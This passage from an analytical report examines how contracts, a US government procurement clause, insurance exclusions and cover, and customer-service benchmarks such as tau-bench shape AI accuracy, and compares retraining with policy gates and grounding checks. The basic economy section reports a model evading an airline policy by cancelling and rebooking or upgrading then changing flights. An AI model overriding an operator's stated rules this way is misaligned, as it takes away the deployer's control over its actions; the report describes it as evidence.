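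Complaints from the industry suggest that contracts guaranteeing a model's outputs are still uncommon. Strauss (2026), in *Enterprise AI has a trust problem*, calls for such guarantees in place of promises of best efforts. Sweeney (2026), in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, complains that vendors sell a licence and then transfer the risk to the customer. Sweeney wants vendors to share responsibility for the results they advertise. Both are opinion pieces, so they are better evidence of what some people in the industry want than of what contracts contain.

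Sweeney also cites a 2026 survey by Gartner, a research firm. It found that only 22% of organisations had expanded AI across several business units or adopted an AI-first approach, yet 85% of managers responsible for business functions planned to spend more on it that year. Vendors can refuse to accept more liability partly because customers plan to spend more anyway.

Sweeney argues that a contract is less useful than the ability to leave, because a contract compensates the customer only after the damage is done. In 2011 a major database supplier stopped developing software for a type of server on which many companies ran their most important systems. Those companies had contracts but no alternative. An airline that can switch models within a week can credibly threaten to leave, even if its supplier guarantees nothing. Some contracts make leaving easier than others. Anthropic's standard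 customers can cancel at any time, whereas an OpenAI customer that has committed to a minimum spend generally owes that amount even if it leaves.

### The US government's accuracy clause

The US government has obtained a promise about training that private customers don't get in the standard terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, issued a language-model contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that a contractor must use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model to prioritise accuracy when users ask for facts or analysis. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

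The contractor must tell the government within seven days about any material change that makes the outputs significantly less truthful or weakens the model's safeguards. The government can also run its own automated tests for truthfulness and suspend use of the model at any time. Many private buyers cannot check accuracy for themselves. Under its standard terms, OpenAI promises notice only if an update materially reduces the functionality of its services.

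The clause also overrides conflicting commercial terms, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a note by the law firm Wiley. A contractor could not rely on a standard disclaimer of accuracy to avoid its duty to make reasonable efforts. The contractor must also pass the clause to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate a model that processes government data. The clause could therefore apply to a developer that has no contract with the government, such as one whose model runs inside another company's product.

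The GSA narrowed that reach after industry objected. Its early draft from February, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), met what Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes as substantial pushback. In June, the agency added a cap on liability for decommissioning costs and a chance for contractors to fix problems before termination. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the requirements still extended through the entire supply chain.

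Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June draft. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that their complaints included the draft's "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that obligations should depend on who handles the data, not who built the model. The final clause largely adopts his position and applies only to subcontractors that handle government data. It would still cover a developer that runs its model on its own servers and receives the government's questions, but probably not one that licenses a copy to another company and never sees the data.

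The promise is also modest, since "reasonable efforts" is a fault standard with no maximum error rate. The contractor shows compliance mainly through documents, including statements from subcontractors and records of how it vetted them. If the government ends the contract because of a breach, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the order (for example, $1 million on a $4 million order). The prospect of losing federal business is probably a stronger incentive.

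The clause's stated purpose is to safeguard government data, and its language on accuracy replaced a disputed passage about ideological bias, so it does not seem to be a response to liability for false statements. The GSA could insist on these terms because it is a very large customer. By early December 2026 the clause had been in force for less than seven weeks, which is too short to show whether it would change how any developer trains a model.

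Government buyers can use their purchasing power to press for fewer limits on how they use a model. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes a dispute earlier in 2026 between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which reportedly demanded that the company allow its model to be used for "all lawful purposes". Federal agencies were then ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology.

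## Insurers that exclude, test or cover AI errors

An airline that compensates passengers for its chatbot's mistakes can recover little from the model's developer, because standard contracts cap most liability at 12 months' fees. It may turn to an insurer for the rest. An insurer that expects to pay for errors has a reason to want fewer of them, and *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) lists the tools it can use: risk-based prices, conditions for getting a policy, and exclusions. Together these could turn the airline's liability into a standard for models. So far, US insurers have mostly prepared to exclude AI, while a few specialists have begun to test AI systems and cover their errors.

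### How an insurer could influence a model

In the earlier invented example, 1,000 businesses rent one model and each expects to lose $20,000 a year over false answers. An insurer that could measure each bot's error rate would charge about $20,000 to cover a bot with no precautions, $10,000 for one with a $3,000 filter and $4,000 for one running on a retrained model, plus a margin. A business could then compare premiums instead of judging the developer's claims. If the insurer couldn't tell the bots apart, it would have to charge every business the same premium, and a business with full cover would save nothing by buying a filter or a better model.

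Insurers have set safety standards before. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that fire insurers in 1896 founded the body behind many US fire codes, and that car insurers funded the institute whose crash-test ratings have shaped vehicle design. *Operational Agency* (2026) expects AI insurers to run their own audits and to refuse cover, or charge prohibitive prices, for demonstrably unsafe designs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that businesses that know which AI risks they bear have a financial reason to prefer audited models, which gives developers a reason to seek audits.

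The record of cyber insurance is less encouraging. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that insurers will struggle to price the risk of a particular AI company, partly because most of the expertise is inside the industry, but argues that they can still make cover conditional on good practices, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). That example suggests such conditions would mostly affect the safeguards around a model, because an insurer can check whether a firm has a second login step or an output filter more easily than it can check how well a developer trained the model.

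An insurer with hundreds of customers on the same model would gain more from retraining it than any single deployer would, which might help with the free-rider problem. But insurers also fear having so many customers rely on one model. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, said insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Insurance works by pooling losses that are mostly unrelated, and a fault in a shared model could affect every policyholder at once.

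### What the new exclusions remove

Many businesses carry commercial general liability insurance, which covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation and invasion of privacy. Older policies don't mention AI. Levine, Pappas and Zullo (2025), lawyers who act for policyholders, argue that these policies should therefore cover injuries caused by AI as they would any other injuries.

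In January 2026 three optional exclusions became available to insurers. They come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy wording. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of them:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for all three kinds of injury if they arise out of generative AI.
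- CG 40 48 removes it only for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes it for bodily injury and property damage under the separate cover for products and completed work.

Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, notes that the broadest form defines generative AI as any machine-learning system or model that can create content or responses, which would include a support bot. He expects disputes over how far the exclusions extend. Nick Studer of Marsh, another large broker, gives a reason to expect them in Saini (2026), *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, arguing that where AI merely changes an existing risk, nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes of a loss.

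The ISO exclusions probably matter little to an airline worried that its chatbot will invent fare rules. A passenger who overpays for a ticket has suffered no bodily injury, property damage or defamation, so general liability insurance would probably never have covered a claim like *Moffatt*. The exclusions would remove cover if the chatbot defamed somebody or gave advice that led to an injury.

Claims over costly professional mistakes more often fall under errors and omissions insurance, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much broader AI exclusion for those policies. According to Insurance Journal, it removes cover for the use or development of AI, including any communication that the policyholder creates with it. It also applies when a policyholder fails to notice that someone else's content was AI-generated. CSIS quotes a Berkley filing that excludes claims involving "any actual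 or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder might lose cover just because a claimant alleges that AI was used. An airline with this exclusion would have to pay for its chatbot's false answers itself.

### How widely insurers have adopted them

*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 had taken effect. The records are regulatory filings, and an insurer that files in many states probably accounts for many of them. A later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), uses the same figure, but the data do not support its headline's claim about policies.

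A filing lets an insurer add an exclusion but doesn't require it to. More than 60 insurers filed for one in 2026, according to CSIS, and The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. AIG, one of the insurers that filed, said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. In July Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, so the number of deployers that have lost cover is unknown.

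CSIS nevertheless calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of American AI deployment. That seems premature, because so many exclusions are still optional for insurers and Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, described claims so far as "very limited". If insurers do start using the exclusions widely, businesses could struggle to replace the lost cover. Rosanes reports that no insurer offers a replacement on state-approved terms, whereas businesses could already buy separate cyber policies when ISO dealt with cyber risk.

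An exclusion applies to accurate and inaccurate models alike, so a deployer doesn't get better insurance terms by choosing a more accurate one. But the exclusion leaves the deployer with the full loss, so a large airline may take more care than it would with insurance. A small travel agency that couldn't pay a large judgment has less reason to be careful. Either firm could also use its bot for fewer tasks.

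### Cover that pays when accuracy falls

Some companies sell cover for AI errors. Armilla sells cover backed by insurers in the Lloyd's of London market. Munich Re, a reinsurer, sells performance cover called aiSure. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, links its insurance to a certificate called AIUC-1.

| Cover | What triggers payment | What the assessor examines | When |
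|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla | Performance well below initial expectations | The AI model and its likely deterioration | Before cover begins |
| Munich Re | A missed target for accuracy or error rate | The performance of a particular AI product | Before cover begins, then against the target |
| AIUC | Financial loss from hallucinations, or leaked data | The whole agent and the firm's documents | Tests every quarter, audit every year |

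Armilla's policy covers losses when a chatbot's performance declines, so one wrong answer is not enough for a payout. *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors*, a Financial Times report that Armilla republished, gives the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. If it answered 10,000 fare questions a month, its wrong answers would rise from 500 to 1,500. A chatbot that had been 85% accurate from the start would make just as many mistakes, but the policy might pay nothing because the chatbot's performance had not declined.

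The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* reports that, according to Armilla, the policy would have covered Air Canada's loss if the airline's chatbot had performed far below expectations. A single outdated sentence about refunds would probably not have met that condition. In its press release, the lead insurer, Chaucer, describes the product more broadly, as cover for hallucinations, declining performance and legal defence. The law firm Browne Jacobson interprets the product as designed for performance that declines over time, which fits the Financial Times example better.

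Armilla has some influence over which systems firms use. Chaucer told the Financial Times that it would refuse to insure systems it judged too prone to break down. But the trigger for a payout concerns a system's stability more than its accuracy. A rented model can also get worse at a task when its developer updates it, so an insurer may favour developers that keep old versions available.

Munich Re's cover comes closer to a behavioural guarantee. The insurer and the customer agree on a separate target for each model and guarantee, according to Dennis Bertram of Mosaic, quoted in The Royal Gazette. Mosaic is an insurer that sells the cover with Munich Re. Mixides (2026) reports in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* that developers and vendors can buy up to 15 million in euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. A developer could use the cover to promise an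 airline 97% accuracy on fare questions and have the insurer pay if the model fell short.

Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) describe the insured risk as errors above the expected number. The developer still bears the cost of ordinary errors, so it keeps some reason to reduce them. This kind of cover can also put a price on mistakes too small to sue over. Munich Re describes it as suited to frequent, minor errors that add up to a large loss. A test of the bot's answers could count such errors even if no passenger brought a claim. But the payment would go to the airline or its supplier, and passengers would get nothing unless the airline passed it on.

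A firm could meet its accuracy target without a better model, as with Nolla's agreement rate in Utah. The cover suits some products better than others. Munich Re evaluated and insured a mortgage-screening tool, according to CSIS, and the tool's decisions are probably easier to score than a chatbot's conversations.

Some insurers don't offer AI coverage to deployers like the airline. AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber insurance in October 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models. CSIS explains that an insurer can check training data and testing more easily when its customer controls the model.

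### AIUC-1 and its linked insurance

Rune Kvist, AIUC's founder, compares its work to crash tests. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies," he told Fortune (2025). According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, outside auditors accredited by AIUC assess a firm's controls. AIUC runs the technical tests and then decides whether to issue the certificate.

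The tests examine behaviour. ElevenLabs, an AI voice company, put its agents through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, according to Limebear's article on the company's own website, *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* reproduces a mandatory control requiring outside experts to evaluate hallucinated outputs at least every three months. The firm must also record what it did about the results and how long that took.

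AIUC tests the agent as the firm has set it up, including its prompts, filters, documents and permissions. It argues that testing the underlying model alone can't establish whether a deployment has appropriate controls. This is sensible for an airline, whose passengers care about the answers they receive, but it means a firm can pass without a better model. AIUC's examples of evidence include citations, labels on uncertain answers, and safeguards that keep answers grounded in documents. Limebear describes the repair stage as fixing gaps in "guardrails, legal policies, or technical implementations". "Technical implementations" could include retraining, but most of the list is outside the model.

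ElevenLabs' customers can also reuse its certification work. Limebear writes that they start with up to 75% of the requirements already met and typically finish in four weeks. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, certified its voice agent in four weeks, with less than two hours of engineering work to configure the tests. A customer that certifies this quickly is unlikely to have retrained a large model. But if ElevenLabs improved its shared platform to pass, all these customers would benefit.

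In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, an independent critique, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser observes that the certified company chooses its auditor and which agent to submit, and that it can satisfy some of the controls on safety and harm to society with documents alone. AIUC also writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took payment from the companies they rated.

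AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. How strong that incentive is depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, reports that traditional insurers back the policy, so they may bear much of each loss. The account of what triggers payment also comes from this summary, which is a weak substitute for the policy's wording. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* adds that the policy covers agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. The insurance therefore applies at the level of the supplier, not the firm that deals with the public.

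### No documented case of retraining

No public evidence shows that an insurer's requirement has led a developer to retrain a model. ElevenLabs is the closest case, because it builds its own voice models and its agents went through AIUC's tests. But the account of what certification involves comes from the company's marketing and doesn't mention any change to a model's weights. Armilla and Munich Re also have products to sell, and their descriptions are better evidence of what they offer than of what their customers changed. An insurer may have obtained such a change privately, since underwriting negotiations are rarely public.

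Insurers also have limited leverage over the largest developers. CSIS cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, which is small compared with the multibillion-dollar claims against AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A developer that keeps its risk in a captive has fewer outside insurers to satisfy.

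Deployers could still pass the pressure on to developers if their premiums depended on which model they rented. An airline would then have a reason to switch to a model that was cheaper to insure, and developers would have a reason to compete on accuracy. According to CSIS, though, insurers generally can't see which models their customers are running.

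## Training or filtering: what tests of customer-service agents show

An insurer or airline can use a standard test to measure how often a support bot breaks company policy. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released the best-known one, τ-bench (tau-bench), in June 2024. Scores on it and its successors give some evidence about whether developers can train models not to make wrong promises or deployers have to filter those promises out.

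### A simulated airline desk

In the airline version of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the model plays a support agent. It receives a written policy on matters such as baggage, refunds and ticket changes, and tools, which are functions that look up or change records in a made-up booking database. A second language model plays the customer and follows a script that the agent can't see. The test has 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, each written so that the policy permits only one outcome.

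When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final version. It also searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed, such as the amount saved. The agent passes only if both checks succeed. The tools enforce some of the policy's rules and leave the rest to the model, so an agent that tries to cancel a ticket in violation of the policy may well succeed.

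Grading by database is quick and objective, but it can miss a false promise. Suppose the agent, like Air Canada's chatbot, tells a passenger that she can fly first and claim a bereavement refund afterwards. The promise doesn't change the database, and the search of the messages misses it too, because it only checks whether the agent left out true facts. Some researchers add written assertions, for example that the agent should refuse a request, but these catch only the errors that their writers thought of. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counts a task as successful only if such assertions also hold.

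### Succeeding every time

A support bot answers the same question for many passengers, so its average score can be misleading. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at a task. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance that eight attempts all succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes, C(c, k) / C(n, k), and average it over the tasks. An agent that succeeds in four of eight attempts at a task scores 6/28, or 21%, for k = 2.

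The result also depends on how failures are spread across tasks. An agent that always succeeds at 90% of the tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^8 of 90%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model in the original study, averaged 61.2% on the retail tasks. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. The actual figure was just under 25%, so it handled some tasks dependably and failed others repeatedly.

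An airline can find repeated failures by testing before launch, but intermittent ones are harder to catch. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, runs the airline tasks continuously. Its *τ²-Bench* page describes a run in which GPT-4o mini correctly refused to cancel a booking. In another run of the same task, the model cancelled the booking and promised a $208 refund.

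### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, GPT-4o completed only 35.2% of the airline tasks. When Yao and colleagues deleted the policy from the system prompt, GPT-4o's airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. It lost just 4.4 points on the retail tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense. The weaker GPT-3.5 had apparently made little use of the airline policy, since its score only fell from 10.8% to 9.6% without it. A deployer's instructions therefore help only as far as the developer has trained the model to follow them.

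Later versions were harder. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added telecom support, where the customer also has tools and the agent must talk them through a repair. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a bank whose policies and products are described across 698 documents. Sierra's March 2026 announcement of *τ³-Bench* also covers phone calls with accents, background noise and interruptions. Under those conditions, voice agents completed 26% to 38% of tasks, compared with about 85% for text models that reason before they reply.

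The table compares earlier and later scores. The recent airline score comes from OpenRouter, the recent telecom score from LLM Stats' aggregator page *Tau2 Telecom*, and the recent banking score from *τ³-Banking Benchmark* by the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis. The earlier telecom score and the later retail score come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on that model's abilities and risks.

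| Tasks | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT-4o, 61.2% | Claude Opus 4.5, 88.9% |
| Airline | GPT-4o, 35.2% | GPT-5.1, 80.0% (November 2026) |
| Telecom | Claude Opus 4.1, 71.5% | Claude Opus 4.6, 99.3% |
| Banking | GPT-5.2, 25.5% | Qwen3.8 Max, 51.3% |

These comparisons are rough because the testers used different set-ups. GPT-4o scores 43.8% on the airline tasks in OpenRouter's runs, nearly nine points more than in 2024, though the model had not improved. But the gap between 43.8% and 80.0% is far too large for the set-up to explain.

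Faults in the test also hold down the airline scores. Princeton's *Benchmark* page on the original version lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks. Its page on a cleaned version, also called *Benchmark*, says some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy barred it from cancelling. One agent completed 83.1% of the 26 remaining tasks, according to *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an agent with the same accuracy a compliance score of 0.98 out of 1, while an agent that completed 44.6% of the tasks scored 0.78. Most of the best agents' remaining failures therefore seem to be mistakes that don't break the rules.

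### The basic economy loophole

Anthropic's system card describes a test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed by finding two ways around an airline's policy. The policy prohibited changes to basic economy bookings, and the correct response in the test's answer key was to refuse them. The model sometimes cancelled the booking and made a new one. At other times it upgraded the passenger to a higher cabin, where the policy allowed changes, and then moved the flight. When a simulated customer needed to travel after a death in the family, the model's written reasoning included "This is heartbreaking."

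According to Anthropic's launch post, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, the test "technically scored this as a failure" because nobody had anticipated this way of helping. The boundary is unclear. In an example Yao and colleagues used to illustrate the test in 2024, the correct response was to refuse to change a basic economy flight and suggest cancelling and rebooking.

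Anthropic corrected this and other problems in the tasks and sent its fixes to the test's creators. Opus 4.5's airline score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%. It had practically tied with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the original tasks but led by ten points on the corrected ones. Anthropic had a conflict of interest in correcting a test of its own models, but Princeton also found widespread faults, and Sierra later adopted fixes from both Anthropic and Amazon.

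The loophole behaviour persisted across several saved versions of the model that Anthropic tested. It disappeared when Anthropic reworded the policy to prohibit changing a booking by any route. An airline could make the same correction in its system prompt, but another airline using the model would have to find and close the loopholes in its own policy. Anthropic had also added instructions aimed at the model's known mistakes, so its reported scores depended partly on prompting.

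Liability would do little to correct this type of error. The passenger got the flight she wanted and has nothing to sue over. The airline bears the loss, so it has a commercial reason to fix the policy.

### Developers grade themselves on these tests

Developers clearly pay attention to these tests. Anthropic reports its results and helped repair the tasks. LLM Reference's *tau-bench*, an aggregator page, records that Aleph Alpha, another developer, published retail, airline, telecom and banking scores for its Kolibri-1 model in autumn 2026. Sierra calls τ-bench the "de facto standard" for researchers, model builders and businesses. Sierra benefits if this is true, but the number of models with published scores supports the claim.

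Researchers also train models for this kind of work. *MUA-RL* (2025) trains a model in conversations with simulated users through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and tests it on τ-bench and τ²-bench. *CAST* (2026) trains models to use tools reliably over long tasks and measures the result with pass^k. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) trains service agents to balance usefulness against cost. These papers don't establish that the largest developers have trained their commercial models this way.

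Deployers' needs therefore do reach the firms that train models. Sierra turned what it wanted from a support agent into a public benchmark, and developers adopted it as a measure of progress without any contract that guaranteed a score.

It is much harder to show that liability caused any of this. τ-bench appeared four months after the *Moffatt* decision, but Yao and colleagues and Sierra explain it by the need for agents that finish tasks reliably. A bot that can't rebook a flight is a poor product whether or not customers can sue. The scoring also suggests a motive other than liability, because it is based mainly on the database. Firms worried about false statements would probably have designed a test that checked for them.

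If claims against deployers were influencing training, models' customer-service skills should improve faster than skills that attract no such claims. Two recent OpenAI models don't fit that pattern. In OpenRouter's October 2026 results, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 74.7% of the airline customer-service tasks and the newer GPT-6 Astra completed 68.0%. But when Artificial Analysis tested them on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of difficult computing tasks, Astra scored 59.1% and Sol 39.9%. This is weak evidence, because Artificial Analysis ran both models at their highest effort and OpenRouter may not have in its routine runs.

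Because the τ-bench tasks are public, a developer could also train for the test. OpenRouter argues that leaked tasks matter less in τ-bench than in question-and-answer tests, since the model still has to carry out each step. Artificial Analysis has been giving more weight to tests with private tasks or answers, partly to prevent gaming. In September 2026 it replaced the banking tasks in its main index with AutomationBench-AA, which has a private set of 657 business workflows.

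### Why models guess

Many false answers about fares begin when a model doesn't know the rule and produces something plausible. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at OpenAI, trace this partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to invent at least 20% of birthdays after this stage, even if every sentence in the text was true.

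An airline's current fare rules may be harder for a model to get right than rare birthdays, because the rules might not appear in its training text at all. More training can't supply a rule the airline wrote last week, but it could teach the model to answer "I don't know."

Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage models from admitting uncertainty. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with even a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit. They argue that a few specialised hallucination tests can't do much to counter this, because developers still compete on the main benchmarks.

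They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the expected score from answering is minus one point at 80% confidence and plus half a point at 95%. For a threshold of 75%, the paper gives the penalty as two points, but the formula gives three.

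### Liability as a penalty for wrong answers

An airline that pays for its bot's mistakes faces a similar calculation. Suppose a correct answer saves $5 in staff time, a false answer costs $45 in compensation on average, and handing the passenger to an employee neither saves nor costs anything. The bot should then answer only when it is more than 90% sure, because 45/(5 + 45) is 0.9. If only a quarter of misled passengers claim compensation, a false answer costs the airline $11.25 on average and the threshold drops to 69%. If nobody can claim, and the airline ignores its reputation, the bot should answer every question, however unsure it is.

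Liability therefore resembles the penalty that Kalai and colleagues recommend, but it falls on the airline. The developer decides how to reward the model during training and may bear none of the losses. The resemblance is even weaker under a fault standard.

If the instructions stated the threshold, the developer would train the model to follow any threshold, and the deployer would choose one that reflected its own costs. An airline might require 90% confidence for questions about refunds and much less for suggestions about what to pack. The model would have to estimate its own reliability accurately, and Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models can.

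Some newer tests do penalise false answers. Artificial Analysis's September 2026 index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on a test of factual knowledge and another 5% to avoiding hallucinations on the same test. In AutomationBench-AA, breaking a single guardrail reduces a task's score to zero. GPT-6 Astra completed every objective without a violation in 41.6% of the workflows, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 28.3%. Astra's result was the best among the models Artificial Analysis highlighted. Incomplete tasks also count as failures, so the models didn't necessarily break a rule in every other workflow.

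Small models still guess often. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) found that ten open models from five families answered when they should have abstained, at rates between 13% and 43%. A travel agency that picks a small model to save money may therefore get a bot that guesses more. Size was an unreliable guide, though, since the larger of two Ministral models made this mistake more often than the smaller one.

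Training a model to abstain can also go too far. A bot that refuses everything will never invent a fare rule, and some tests reward such a bot. OpenRouter points out that when the correct outcome is a refusal, an agent passes if it changes nothing, even if it ignored the customer's question. In the airline's calculation, each correct answer saves $5, which gives the airline a reason to want a bot that answers questions.

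### Rules between the model and the booking system

The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and put a gate in front of its tools. The gate is a program that checks each attempted change to a record against the company's rules and the current database. If the change would break a rule, the gate blocks it and returns an error message to the model.

τ²-bench suits this approach because its tools are so permissive. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that 78% of the failures it observed on the airline tasks left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error, so a deployer would have received no warning. The airline policy itself warns twice that the booking software doesn't check the cancellation rules, as *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) notes. A real airline's booking system probably enforces many such rules already, as the British shop's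 ordering system did. Some of the benefit that researchers measure may therefore come from restoring checks that ordinary business software would include.

Someone has to turn the written policy into rules that a program can apply. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, the support model wrote 16 rules in a single step, and they gave the right verdict in 32 of 33 test cases. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), people reviewed and corrected a model's drafts to produce 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean, a language that mathematicians use for computer-checked proofs. These rules cover only the parts of the policy that a check on the tools can enforce. Two are stricter than the policy, so they might block a legitimate request.

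Wrongly blocked requests are the main harm to customers. *PolicyGuard* (2026) shows them by dividing the 50 airline tasks into 24 where the agent must refuse and 26 where it must act. A gate that blocked everything would do well on the first group but fail the second.

The best evidence that a gate can avoid this comes from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without one. When the gate intervened, compliance improved and the agents completed their tasks about as often as they did without it. The gate blocked nothing in 117 of the paired airline conversations. If each model attempted each of the 50 tasks once, there were 150 pairs, and the gate intervened in the other 33, or 22%. The checks took a median of 0.72 milliseconds with 32 agents running at once, which is too short for passengers to notice.

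Violations are hard to measure because a study that graded the gate by the gate's own rules would miss anything those rules left out. *NOMOS* (2026) avoids this by using a separate, hand-written set of 16 airline rules and 11 retail rules, but two of the retail rules were added only after an audit. A real airline's policy is longer and changes more often, so its gate will probably have gaps too.

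These experiments compare the same model with and without a gate, so they can't show whether retraining would have worked better. But prices give a deployer some reason to choose the gate. In OpenRouter's October results, Claude Fable 5 led with 79.9% at $0.92 per task, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash scored 78.2% at $0.014. An airline could rent the cheaper model and spend part of the savings on a gate, without asking a developer to change the model.

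### Checking what the bot says

If the rules are right and the records are accurate, a gate on the booking system can guarantee that prohibited actions won't happen, however persuasive the customer or confused the model. Training can't guarantee this. The guarantee still holds if the company changes models, but it applies only to that company's systems, and the company has to rewrite the rules whenever its policy changes.

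But such a gate controls only actions, and the airline is also liable for what its bot says. If the bot promises a refund and then tries to issue it, the gate blocks the payment, but the passenger is left with a promise that the airline won't honour, as Moffatt was. *PolicyGuard* reduces this risk by having a second model read the conversation as well as the policy. When it blocks an action, it removes the agent's latest turn and explains how to proceed. It still runs only when the agent tries to change a record, so it doesn't check a false answer to a simple question.

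Grounding addresses the answers themselves, but giving a model the right documents is not enough. On the banking tasks, the best score was 25.5% when the models had to search for the relevant documents, and only 39.7% when Shi and colleagues gave them exactly the documents each task required. The models often failed to carry out the correct policy even when they had it. Kalai and colleagues add that a model trained to guess will also guess when its search finds nothing useful.

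A deployer can add a grounding check, in which a second model compares each answer with the documents before the passenger sees it. The check will make mistakes. Suppose a bot gives 10,000 answers a month, 300 of them false, and the check catches 90% of the false answers but also rejects 3% of the true ones. It would block 270 false answers and 291 true ones, and let 30 false answers through.

Suppose the developer retrains the model so that it gives only 100 false answers. With the same check, 10 would reach passengers, so training and filtering work well together here. But the check would now reject 297 true answers to stop 90 false ones. If the airline pays an employee to handle every rejected answer, the check becomes harder to justify as the model improves.

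The retrained model and the second model can make errors rarer, but neither can guarantee a particular answer. Retraining does, however, reduce errors for every firm that adopts the new version. To guarantee the wording of a refund rule, an airline would have to stop the model from writing it and show passengers a text approved by staff. The accuracy of that text would still depend on the staff who update it.

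## ChatGPT's blocked names: a filter as the answer to defamation claims

An airline knows passengers will ask about refunds, so its staff can approve an answer in advance. OpenAI cannot approve answers about every person ChatGPT's users might ask about, and ChatGPT has sometimes responded to such questions with invented crimes. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, so it could respond to a complaint by retraining the model. For at least one complainant, it appears to have instead blocked ChatGPT from printing his name.

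### Six names that ended a chat

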